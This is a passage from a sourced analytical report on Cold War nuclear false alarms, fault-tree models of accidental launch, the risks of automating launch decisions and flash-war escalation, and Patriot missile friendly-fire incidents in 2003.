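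The difference between these explanations matters because better labels and training might prevent a repeat if one technician picked up the wrong tape. But if test data reached the live display by a route that four months of investigation could not reproduce, nobody could be sure that the route had been closed. The tape story is still common, and appears in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

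Accounts also disagree about the level of alert. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but the *New York Times* reported at the time that missile bases went on a "low level alert". The best-known scene may come from a different alarm. In his memoirs, Robert Gates, a former CIA director, writes that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling President Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates and the National Security Archive's 2012 account place the call on 9 November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, since that alarm began at about 2:25 a.m. in Washington and filled the screens with numbers made of twos and zeros.

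### A faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other three posts to check the communication lines. The messages used the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. In 1980, a failing 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. In *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Carter, U.S. Defense Secretary Harold Brown traced three false warnings to the multiplexer that contained the chip. A multiplexer combines several streams of data for transmission.

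The first false alarm, on 28 May, lasted six seconds, and officers ignored it. The second, on 3 June, lasted about half an hour. The timeline below combines the Senate inquiry's findings with declassified Pentagon and NORAD papers, which disagree on some details.

| Minutes after first display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 after 18 seconds |
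| 2 | Its duty controller orders crews to their bombers and tankers to start the engines |
| 4 | The screen has cleared, and crews shut down the engines but stay on board |
| 6 | The screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon duty officer calls a Missile Display Conference |
| 24 | The duty officer raises it to a Threat Assessment Conference |
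| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 32 | The Threat Assessment Conference ends |
| 33 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

The false numbers appeared only on the displays that depended on NORAD's messages. Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon also received data directly from satellites and from the coastal radars that watched for submarine missiles, which showed no launches. NORAD's staff in Colorado also saw no attack. From these two independent checks, the officers could tell that the fault was somewhere between the sensors and the displays with the false numbers.

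The alarm's escalation is harder to explain. Senators Hart and Goldwater, who investigated for the Armed Services Committee, found in *Report on Recent False Alerts* (1980) that officers at all the posts were convinced the data were wrong before the Pentagon's duty officer called the Threat Assessment Conference. The senators accepted that the purpose of the call was to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference also triggered protective measures, and within two minutes an airborne command post in the Pacific had taken off. The officers had no procedure for a display that everyone thought was broken, so they used the one for a possible attack.

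NORAD then restored its computers to their 3 June configuration to try to reproduce the fault. It also installed a program change to catch any repeat, but Brown told Carter that the change did not immediately identify the error when it recurred on 6 June. Strategic Air Command again ordered its crews to start their engines, although NORAD was looking for this fault. The Missile Display Conference ended four minutes after the first false numbers appeared, and Strategic Air Command stayed on alert for another 13 minutes.

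The chip does not explain all the false readings, because stray twos could turn 0000 into 2020 but could not produce the 9,000 missiles that the Maryland centre saw on 28 May or the six that the Pentagon saw on 6 June. Brown also reported that NORAD could not get the suspected circuit to fail again in tests. He told Carter to expect further false alerts from unrelated faults, but said that the people reading the data would ensure "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken".

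### Petrov and the Soviet satellites, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow when the computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. All five were false alarms, caused by reflected sunlight that the satellites registered as rocket exhaust. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes a tense period in which the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe and NATO was about to hold a military exercise.

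Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained, according to Physics Today, that he expected the United States to open a nuclear war with a barrage rather than five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites. The ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, found nothing. Petrov later said that 23 minutes had passed before he could be sure. Russia has not published a log of the night, so the timing depends on his memory.

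Petrov had no authority to launch anything. The computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three levels of command above his bunker would have assessed it: the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Popular versions of the story give him a larger role. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), for example, reports that "only a doubting overnight officer stopped the Soviets from launching".

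A satellite report alone was also unlikely to lead to a launch. Specialists disagree about whether the Soviet Union would have fired before any warheads landed. Blair thought it had kept that option, but Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, told Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) that the standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory. Even by General Korobushin's account, commanders waited for radar to confirm an attack, and on 26 September there was nothing for the radars to track. The more realistic danger was that the General Staff would issue a preliminary command, which prepares the forces to carry out a launch order but does not launch anything.

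That would still have been a serious step at such a time, because American intelligence might have noticed the preparations. Petrov did not know what would happen if he confirmed the alarm, and nobody knows now. The satellites' designers were proud that computers rather than people assessed the signals, so an officer who contradicted the computer was taking a personal risk. He deserves credit for his judgement even if he did not personally prevent a nuclear war.

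### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Norway's northwest coast to study the northern lights. According to EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, it was a four-stage Black Brant XII that climbed to 1,453 kilometres. To Russian radar operators, it looked like an American Trident missile launched from a submarine. Russian planners had worried about a single missile of this kind, because a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could blind their radars before a larger attack.

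Norway had notified more than 30 countries of the launch, including Russia, but nobody passed the notice on to the radar crews. The failure was administrative, and neither the radar nor its computers malfunctioned badly. The mistake became clear when further tracking showed the rocket heading towards Spitsbergen and away from Russia. According to most accounts, this took minutes, though one Russian newspaper put the whole episode at about half an hour.

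Sources dispute how far up the chain of command the alarm went. NTI's *When Yeltsin Reached for the Nuclear Briefcase* reports that Russian submarines scrambled and officials gave President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase for a counterstrike. Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA official, called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. The main evidence is Yeltsin's statement, printed on 27 January, that he had used his "black" suitcase the day before to contact his defence minister and generals and had followed the rocket's path with them. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, also wrote that the alert reached the briefcase, but that it reportedly never reached the crews at the missile bases.

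Podvig told Russia Matters that the alarm probably went no higher than the command centre of the early-warning army. He finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the next day, and he rated the incident 3 out of 10 for seriousness. There were motives to exaggerate the incident. The war in Chechnya was making the Russian army look weak, and *Kommersant*, a Moscow newspaper, suggested at the time that the briefcase was a way to remind the West of Russia's nuclear weapons. *Izvestia* later reported that the incident helped the officers who ran the warning system delay a takeover by the missile forces. *Kommersant*'s article appeared two days after the launch, so the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation is wrong to say that Russian news did not report the incident for a week.

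This doesn't prove that the scene was staged, since Podvig is reasoning from his knowledge of the system and from talks with people who worked on it, while Yeltsin was describing his own actions. But Yeltsin had a reason to boast, and there is no good public evidence that his generals told him to launch. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in the supplement to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, treat the incident as roughly equivalent to a Missile Attack Conference. If Podvig is right, there is no known case of one.

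### What people added, and what they got wrong

In 1979 and 1980, false data appeared on the screens without any sensor having detected a launch. In *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Barrett notes that requiring two types of sensor to agree does not screen out such errors. Comparing satellite and radar data exposed the errors only because people could look at the sensor data separately, or telephone someone who could. An automated chain that received only NORAD's messages could not have distinguished a real attack by 2,020 missiles from a false warning caused by a broken chip.

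People also knew things that nobody had programmed into the machines. They knew that the Moon rises, that relations with Moscow had not collapsed overnight and that new satellites are prone to faults. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues more generally that automation is often brittle and responds less flexibly than people do to the wider context.

But knowledge of context can also mislead. Petrov's best-known reason, that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, was sensible and happened to lead to the right answer. If American officers had used the same test in November 1979 or June 1980, they would have concluded that the attack was real, because their screens showed hundreds or thousands of missiles. Russian officers using it in 1995 would have dismissed the single high-altitude explosion that Russian planners feared. The most reliable protection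 was a second source of information that did not share the first one's fault.

People also caused or prolonged several of the alarms. Engineers ran tests on computers connected to the live warning system and designed a line check that looked like an attack warning. Someone in Russia failed to forward a letter. In June 1980 officers escalated an alarm they did not believe, and Strategic Air Command prepared its bombers twice in four days because of the same fault. After the 1979 alarm, Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, had written that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

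The protective steps are themselves risky, because the other side may see bombers preparing to take off. Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter in November 1979 that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". After the June alarms, journalists asked the Pentagon whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one, which could then set off another American alert. An unnamed official gave no assurance, and said he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones.

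### What a list of near misses can show

Such a list includes only false alarms that ended without nuclear war. One that had started a war would not be counted as a near miss, and might have left no one to record it. The list therefore proves that dangerous errors occur and that people have caught some of them, but it is weak evidence of how often people would fail to catch them. Even a safeguard that failed one time in ten would more likely than not have worked every time in six Threat Assessment Conferences.

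The public record is also incomplete. The public did not learn of the alarm of 28 May 1980 until 2012. Odom's alarm of October 1979 became widely known only with the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). He called it "chilling" because it made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes. Before June 1980, NORAD did not record cases in which its own equipment generated false data, which it said happened two or three times a year. Much less is known about Soviet alarms, and several of the known cases come from the memories of retired officers.

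The number of false alarms after 1980 depends on what counts as one. Marsh wrote that there had been none since then, but the GAO testified in 1985 that "the false events have not stopped". They may both be right, since Marsh counted only displays of missiles heading for territory the United States defended, and left out those that officers resolved by routine checks. The yearly counts stop in 1983, and Barrett and colleagues still had to use them thirty years later because so little newer data was public. Nobody outside government can say whether false alarms have since become rarer because of better computers, or more common because there are more missile-armed countries and more objects in orbit.

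Selection also works in the opposite direction, because frightening versions of a story spread further than dull ones. The stories of the Moon, the tape, Petrov and Yeltsin's briefcase have all become more dramatic in the retelling. An opinion article in Warrior Maven, a defence news site, argues that talk of near misses is exaggerated, since no threat conference has ever asked a president to consider using a nuclear weapon. That is a fair point about the formal procedure, but if Gates's account is accurate, Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter without any Missile Attack Conference, so the absence of such conferences does not show how close a false alarm came to reaching the president.

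The American cases are also a poor guide to a crisis. Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's finding that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, meaning its general assessment of whether an attack was likely. Agreement between any two was enough for high confidence. In a severe crisis the intelligence assessment might already point to an attack, so a false alarm from one type of sensor could be enough to produce high confidence. NORAD was also prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, in case saboteurs were responsible. In 1979 and 1980 officers could wait for a second sensor to confirm the warning, and they had little reason to expect that it would.

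## Models of accidental launch and machine-speed escalation

No accidental nuclear war has happened, so nobody can work out its likelihood from past cases. Analysts divide a possible war into a chain of steps and use the steps that have already happened to estimate the likelihood of the whole chain. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, illustrates this method with Concorde, the supersonic airliner. Concorde had no fatal accidents until July 2000, when a burst tyre punctured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down. Before then, Concorde's tyres had failed ten to a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of Concorde's tyre failures had punctured a fuel tank. An analyst could have measured how often the first two steps happened and estimated the likelihood of the other two from fires on other aircraft.

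Records exist for the early steps toward accidental nuclear war, which are false alarms and crises. The probability of the later steps is harder to estimate than that of an aircraft fire, because it depends on what a leader would decide within minutes, and no leader has ever had to make that decision while a screen showed a convincing false attack.

### The first estimates

Marsh compared two launch policies in her 1985 thesis. She treated the six Threat Assessment Conferences, the second stage of the American alarm procedure, as a rate of one false alarm a year. Under launch on warning, a single false alarm could start a war, so the expected time until war might be as short as one year. She called this a lower bound, since the alarm would also have to last long enough to persuade a president.

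An accidental launch under a launch-under-attack policy would require satellites and radars to give false alarms at the same time. Marsh assumed that carrying out a launch order takes at least three minutes and that an intercontinental missile flies for 30, so the second false alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. She also assumed that false alarms arrive independently and at a constant average rate (a Poisson process). The chance of an alarm within k minutes is then 1 − exp(−λk), where λ is the average number of alarms per minute, and this is close to λk when λk is small. With one alarm a year, the chance of an alarm within 27 minutes is about 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or 0.000051, and the expected wait for two overlapping alarms is 19,467 years. Marsh concluded that the United States would probably never launch by accident under this policy.

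Her result assumes that faults in the two kinds of sensor are independent. The figure of 19,467 years reflects only how rarely two unrelated faults would coincide, so it leaves out any single cause that misleads people about what both kinds of sensor show. A real rocket on a harmless flight can produce both a hot plume and a radar echo, and in 1979 the test data appeared on NORAD's displays as a complete attack.

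Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, reached a far more alarming result. They found that leaders would have almost no time to decide in a crisis unless they adopted launch on warning, and that under this policy a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. Marsh had criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting every Missile Display Conference on a possible threat as a false alarm. In that model, retaliation was also automatic once time ran out. The 50 percent estimate applies only if there is a crisis, and Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how often crises occur.

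### The fault tree

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) combined these approaches in a fault tree, a diagram that starts with an unwanted event at the top and works down through the conditions that could produce it. The event here is an American or Russian launch in response to a false alarm. Conditions are joined by "AND" if all of them must hold and by "OR" if one is enough.

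Three kinds of event can start the chain:

- An alarm reaches the level of a Threat Assessment Conference.
- A lesser alarm, at the level of a Missile Display Conference, remains unresolved during a crisis until the time for a decision runs out.
- Terrorists explode a nuclear weapon in a way that looks like an attack by the other country.

A launch follows only if officers also take the alarm to the final stage, a Missile Attack Conference, and a leader decides to fire. Barrett and colleagues multiply the yearly rate of each kind of alarm by the probability of each further condition, then add the results to get the expected number of launches a year. If that number is x, the chance of at least one launch in a year is 1 − exp(−x).

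The branch for unresolved alarms shows most clearly how time affects the risk. Let w be the decision time, the minutes a leader has before they must launch or lose the chance to, and let y be the mean time officers take to resolve an alarm. If resolution times follow an exponential distribution, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved at the deadline is exp(−w/y). This assumes that officers are as likely to resolve an alarm in its tenth minute, if it is still unresolved by then, as in its first. Barrett and colleagues say they chose the distribution for mathematical reasons rather than from data.

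If a crisis lasts 20 days and alarms arrive at the 1980 rate of 149 a year, the expected number of alarms during the crisis is 149 × 20/365, or 8.2. If y is 3.5 minutes and the alarms indicate intercontinental missiles, which leave 20.25 minutes for a decision, the chance that any one alarm outlasts the deadline is exp(−20.25/3.5), or 0.3 percent. The chance that at least one does is about 2.5 percent. If the alarms indicate submarine missiles, which leave only 3.25 minutes, 40 percent of them outlast the deadline, and the chance that at least one does rises to about 96 percent.

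These figures are for one country. Both decision times are the most likely American values for launch on warning in the supplement to Barrett and colleagues' article. The supplement gives a range of one to six minutes for y, and the next table repeats the calculation across that range.

| Mean time to resolve an alarm | Chance of an unresolved alarm with 20.25 minutes | Chance with 3.25 minutes |
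|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Almost 0 | 27% |
| 3.5 minutes | 2.5% | 96% |
| 6 minutes | 24% | 99% |

Decision time matters more than the number of alarms here because it is in the exponent. Doubling the alarms in the 20.25-minute case raises the chance from 2.5 to about 5 percent, while halving the decision time raises it to 36 percent. For Russia, the most likely decision time after a submarine launch is effectively zero, so every such alarm would be unresolved at the deadline. This is why Barrett and colleagues looked at moving US and Russian missile submarines far from each other's coasts. If both countries did so, and each believed the other had, the median estimate of yearly risk fell from 0.009 to 0.003.

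### What the estimates are worth

In the preprint, dated 28 June 2013, Barrett and colleagues estimate the yearly probability that the United States or Russia will launch on a false alarm. The mean is 0.02, the median is 0.009, and the 90 percent interval runs from 0.0002 to 0.07. They obtained this spread by drawing 10,000 sets of inputs from ranges they considered credible. If they assume that leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the mean falls to 0.01 and the median to 0.003.

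These figures come from the preprint and may differ from those in the published article. The preprint carries a warning that the final version "differs significantly", and the published abstract gives no estimates for comparison.

The top of the interval is 350 times the bottom, which is a fair reflection of the inputs.

| Input | Values used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per year | American counts for 1977–83 | Recorded, but old, and applied to Russia as well |
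| Chance of a US-Russian crisis in a year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Decision time | Varies by country, missile and policy | Optimistic, best-guess and pessimistic values from Wallace and colleagues |
| Mean time to resolve an alarm | 1 to 6 minutes | Earlier models |
| Chance that an alarm indicates an intercontinental missile and not a submarine missile | Anything from 0 to 100% | No data |
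| Chance that a leader launches during a crisis | Anything from 0 to 100% | No data |
| Chance that a leader launches in calmer times | Average of one in three | One incident |

The last two rows matter most for human control, and they are the least certain. Barrett and colleagues estimate these probabilities from cases in which no launch occurred. They start by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then update on the record. After n cases without a launch, the average estimate is 1/(n + 2). They count no cases for a crisis, which gives one half, and one case for calmer times, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, which gives one third. But Podvig doubts that the 1995 alarm ever reached Yeltsin. If he is right, that case should be removed, which would raise the estimate for calmer times to one half.

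The estimated risk depends heavily on such choices, as a rough calculation shows. The average crisis probability in the model is about 2.7 percent a year. If every crisis brought one false alarm to a leader with a 50 percent chance of launching, the yearly risk would be about 1.3 percent, close to the preprint's mean for crises alone. If the leader's chance of launching were 1 percent, the same alarm data would give a risk fifty times smaller.

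The absence of an accidental nuclear war so far rules out only the highest estimates. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without one justify rejecting, at 95 percent confidence, any model whose best estimate is above 8 percent a year. They also note that their median is close to Hellman's figure of about 1 percent a year for the failure of nuclear deterrence. This is weak confirmation, because Hellman's figure covers every cause of nuclear war and they took their crisis rate from his earlier work.

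The models are more useful for comparing policies than for estimating the total risk. A longer decision time lowers the risk under any plausible inputs, even if nobody can say whether the initial risk was one in fifty or one in five thousand.

### Removing the people

People make two of the decisions in the fault tree. Officers decide whether an alarm should go to the final stage, and a leader decides whether to launch. Between 1977 and 1983, a machine that fired at every Threat Assessment Conference would have fired six times, and one that fired at every display conference on a possible threat would have fired 999 times.

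The model also gives a rough idea of how much protection each group of people provides. At the rate of those seven years, the United States would have held about 32 Threat Assessment Conferences in 37 years. If none of them went further, the same formula gives about a 3 percent chance that the next one will. If an automatic step replaced the officers, alarms would therefore reach a decision about thirty times as often. Replacing the leader as well would multiply the launch rate by another two or three. These numbers have all the weaknesses of the model, but they suggest that keeping the president in the loop protects less than it seems to if software has taken over the officers' work.

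A competent designer would know about the earlier false alarms and would not build the machine that fired six times. The designer would set a stricter rule, for example that satellites and radars must both report an attack, that the missiles must be heading for the country's own territory, and that their number must exceed a set minimum. A machine that applied such a rule directly to sensor data would have ignored the faulty chip of June 1980 and the radar error of October 1979. Both kinds of sensor could have detected the real Soviet missiles of March 1980, and one of their possible paths crossed Alaska, so only the minimum number would have been certain to exclude them.

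Each condition also excludes some real attacks. A rule requiring a minimum number of missiles would miss a single warhead exploded at high altitude to blind the radars. A rule requiring detection by two kinds of sensor would fail if an attacker jammed one. Marsh points out that a rule that makes false positives less likely makes false negatives more likely. This is true for a given set of sensors, but better sensors can reduce both.

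Waiting for a second type of sensor to confirm an attack may take too long when the missile comes from a submarine. In Marsh's timings, the second sensor confirms a launch after 5.5 to 9.5 minutes, and a missile fired from near the coast lands after about 12. In the slowest case, this leaves about 2.5 minutes, less than the three she allows for sending and carrying out the launch order. A designer could save time by bypassing the launch crews, as Perimeter's command rockets did, or by accepting confirmation from one type of sensor. Either change would reduce the risk of failing to respond to a real attack, but would also remove a check against launching on a false alarm.

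Even a very strict rule would be hard to trust, because real attacks are rare. Suppose a design reduced false launches from one a year to one in a thousand years. If real attacks were equally rare, half of its launches would be mistakes. No one could confirm the false-launch rate from experience either, because it would take about 3,000 years of operation without a false launch to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below one in a thousand years. Designers would have to rely on simulations, which test a system only against situations that somebody has thought of.

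### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Such accidents require both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that small faults can combine in ways that neither designers nor operators foresee. Tight coupling, as Horowitz and colleagues define it, means that one action directly causes the next, with little time, visibility or opportunity for a person to step in. Complexity produces the unexpected combination of faults, and tight coupling lets it spread before anyone understands it.

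Researchers of the rival high-reliability school studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work for years with few serious accidents. They credited leaders who put safety first, backup systems, constant training, and a culture in which junior staff report mistakes and can stop an operation. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared both theories with the history of American nuclear forces and concluded that Perrow's explained the near-accidents better. Secrecy and fear of blame had kept the organisations from learning, and some safety devices had created new dangers.

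The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 fit both theories. Backup sensors and trained officers exposed every error, as high-reliability theory would predict, but the errors came from tests and line checks meant to make the system safer, as normal accident theory would predict. The fact that no war followed does not settle the argument, because one side can attribute it to good organisation and the other to luck.

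The two schools disagree much less about full automation. Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation can tighten the coupling between components and speed up events until people cannot follow them. It can also repeat one mistake in many places. In 2007 a software fault caused eight F-22 fighters to lose their navigation, fuel systems and some communications when they crossed the International Date Line. Eight human navigators would be unlikely to make the same error at the same moment. The practices the high-reliability school admires, such as telephoning a radar site or letting a junior officer object, also need time and people, so an organisation that removed both could not claim the safety record of those that kept them.

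Better software helps up to a point. Horowitz and colleagues note that NASA eliminated errors in the space shuttle's code, but this took teams of engineers, and the program had only about 500,000 lines, compared with more than 20 million for the F-35 fighter. Military systems, unlike civilian ones, also have to work against an enemy. Sagan describes an "always-never dilemma", in which nuclear forces must always be able to launch at a moment's notice but must never launch by accident or without authority. He considers it effectively impossible to guarantee both.

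### The "flash war" argument

The danger described so far is that a single country's machine makes a mistake. Paul Scharre (one of Horowitz's co-authors) and others also warn of a "flash war", in which the automated systems of two countries react to each other faster than commanders can follow. For example, one side's drones might jam a radar, and the other side's defences might treat the jamming as the start of an attack and shoot the drones down. The first side's missiles might then fire at the defences. Fighting could start this way even though every machine worked as designed and neither government chose to fight.

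Bernard Bereanu proposed a nuclear version in the early 1980s, which Marsh summarises. In his model, a false alarm in the American warning system triggers an American launch, which triggers the Soviet warning system and then a Soviet launch. Only the first alarm is false, because the Soviet sensors detect real missiles. Marsh objected that the two systems were not interlocked, since people on both sides had to act between warning and launch. Her objection depends on how the systems were organised in 1985 and would no longer apply if governments automated those steps.

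Machine-speed escalation is usually compared to the stock market crash of 6 May 2010. US regulators found that a large automated order to sell stock-index futures, in a market already falling, set off rapid trading among other programs. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, mostly within minutes, and soon recovered most of the loss. An automatic five-second pause at the Chicago futures exchange helped stop the fall, and the exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. The crash shows that interacting programs can produce a result that none of their owners intended.

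A war would be worse in two ways. No authority can halt two hostile states the way an exchange halts trading, and nobody can reverse the sinking of a ship the way an exchange cancels trades. A government could program its own forces to pause, but it would fear an enemy attack during the pause. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. Such an agreement would help navies discuss an accident, but it would not stop one in progress.

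In other ways the comparison exaggerates the danger. Trading programs can exchange thousands of orders a second because the market is built to connect them, while weapons have to move, find targets and reload. Drones take minutes or hours to reach a target, which gives people some chance to intervene, though cyber-attacks and jamming can be much faster. Trading firms also gave their programs authority to complete every trade, whereas governments can let a ship defend itself automatically and still reserve larger attacks for commanders. Horowitz argues that leaders generally want to keep control of escalation and avoid limiting their own choices. Financial researchers also have many smaller crashes to study, whereas no flash war is known to have happened.

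A flash war that runs from first skirmish to nuclear exchange without any human decision therefore seems unlikely while people control nuclear launches. A fast conventional battle that leaves leaders with less time and worse information seems more plausible. Horowitz describes how fear of losing such a battle within hours could lead a state to adopt launch on warning, or to authorise commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. He also presents the opposing case, that software able to recognise a missile launch sooner would give a leader more time to think, and that nuclear war plans already allow for sudden defeat in a conventional war. The fault tree supports the point about time, but only if the software does not increase the number of false alarms and officers can resolve them as quickly as before.

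### Who has most reason to automate

Horowitz and colleagues argue that whether a state chooses automation despite the risk of accident depends mainly on how confident it is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state with well-hidden submarines gains little from a faster launch, so the risk of accident is a strong reason not to automate. A state that expects an attack to destroy its missiles, or to kill its leaders before they can give an order, may see every minute of human deliberation as a danger. It might automate its early warning, put nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft or submarines that can stay out for long periods, or prepare an automatic launch.

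Horowitz and colleagues add two other motives, neither of which depends on the machine being good at recognising an attack. A government that fears a coup might automate its nuclear forces to keep control of them among a few trusted people, and a government in a dispute might threaten to automate to frighten its opponent.

Perimeter partly supports the argument. Fear of a disarming strike gave Soviet planners a reason to automate, but fear of an accident probably led them to keep officers in the bunker. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* warns of "creeping automation", in which states add automatic functions gradually. A state could automate more than the Soviet planners did without debating full automation as they had.

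In a 2026 article, Horowitz applies the argument to newer AI and acknowledges that there is not yet enough evidence to test it. The article also describes how one state's technology could push another towards automation. If a state could track mobile missile launchers with drones and AI, or follow submarines through narrow seas with sensors, its rivals might doubt that their own weapons would survive an attack. Such tracking may not work well. An attacker would have to find all the launchers at once and hit them before they moved, and small underwater drones have limited power and poor communications. But Horowitz notes that a state acts on what it believes about its enemy's abilities, so exaggerated claims about AI could have much the same effect as real abilities.

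The states with the strongest motive to automate launch may also be the least able to do it safely. A country with a small arsenal may have few satellites or none, so its system could not check a warning against a second kind of sensor. If its enemy's missiles were close, it would also have little time to decide. Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much in its early years, when its reputation is ahead of its performance, and too little after it has improved. A frightened government that automated early would therefore rely on the system most while it still had little experience of how it fails.

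## Accident investigations of automated air defences

Automated air defences have shot down friendly aircraft, and military boards have investigated how. There has been no accidental launch of a nuclear missile to investigate. The fullest public record comes from the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted three friendly-fire incidents involving the Patriot missile system in 30 days. In two of them, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In the third, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery.

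The Board's full report and the reports of the Army's inquiries are classified. Hawley and his colleagues read documents from those inquiries in 2004, when the Army Research Laboratory made its own assessment, so his two public papers are the closest outsiders can get to those documents.

### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both crew. The Patriot battery was deployed to protect ground troops from ballistic missiles, but it could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions.

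The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, explains how the computer mistook the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. It classified objects by their flight path and other features, including the lack of a friendly identification signal. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent, and the battery crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them.

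An identification friend or foe (IFF) system should have exposed the error. A ground unit sends a coded query, and a transponder in a friendly aircraft answers it. The battery sent an encrypted query, known as Mode 4, and received no reply. Ground staff had checked the Tornado's transponder before take-off, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a type of power failure that might not have triggered a cockpit warning. The battery had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry considered this a contributory factor, though Mode 1 would not have helped if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

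The crew could not easily consult anyone else and knew little about the other air traffic around them. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a nearby battery.

According to the British summary, the crew had about a minute to decide before launching the missile. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users, puts the time at less than ten seconds. The two accounts may refer to different intervals, such as the time since the track appeared and the time left once the computer had labelled it. The difference matters because the British inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew could have waited a little for this if they had a minute, but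 hardly if they had less than ten seconds and were facing what looked like a missile aimed at their own radar.

The British summary does not say whether the battery was in automatic or semi-automatic mode, but it describes a human decision. It adds that the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, and blamed the misidentification on the transponder. The British inquiry also blamed the missile criteria, the rules of engagement, the training, the battery's isolation and the planning of aircraft routes. Its longer list is more useful because the other safeguards have to work when a transponder fails.

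### The F-16

In its one sentence on the F-16 incident, the Defense Science Board states that a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it to be an enemy missile system. According to press reports at the time, the battery's radar locked on to the jet near Najaf on 24 March, and the pilot responded with an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

No Patriot missile was involved, so the battery's firing mode made no difference. CBS News nevertheless called the later F/A-18 loss the third known time that a Patriot had failed to distinguish friendly from enemy targets, which implies that the battery had misidentified the F-16 too. The Board's summary does not state how the computer had labelled the jet or whether the crew meant to fire. The pilot clearly made a mistake much like that of the crew that shot down the Tornado. He had been warned of an imminent attack,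 and he had little time and no reliable way to learn that the battery was on his own side.

### The F/A-18 and the order to get ready

After the Tornado accident, commanders wanted another check before any Patriot fired, so they had the batteries switch their launchers to standby. Hawley explains that the system could then stay in automatic mode but could not attack anything until someone returned a launcher to ready.

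On 2 April a battalion's screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director, the officer controlling the engagement from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted the batteries to prepare. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either did not know or forgot in the rush, so the first available launcher fired. Instead of a missile, the interceptor's seeker found an F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, who was killed.

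On this account, nobody specifically decided to fire. A person changed the state of the launchers, and the software then fired. The standby rule was meant as a safeguard, but it meant that an order that sounded like preparation had the effect of an order to shoot. Hawley also doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft.

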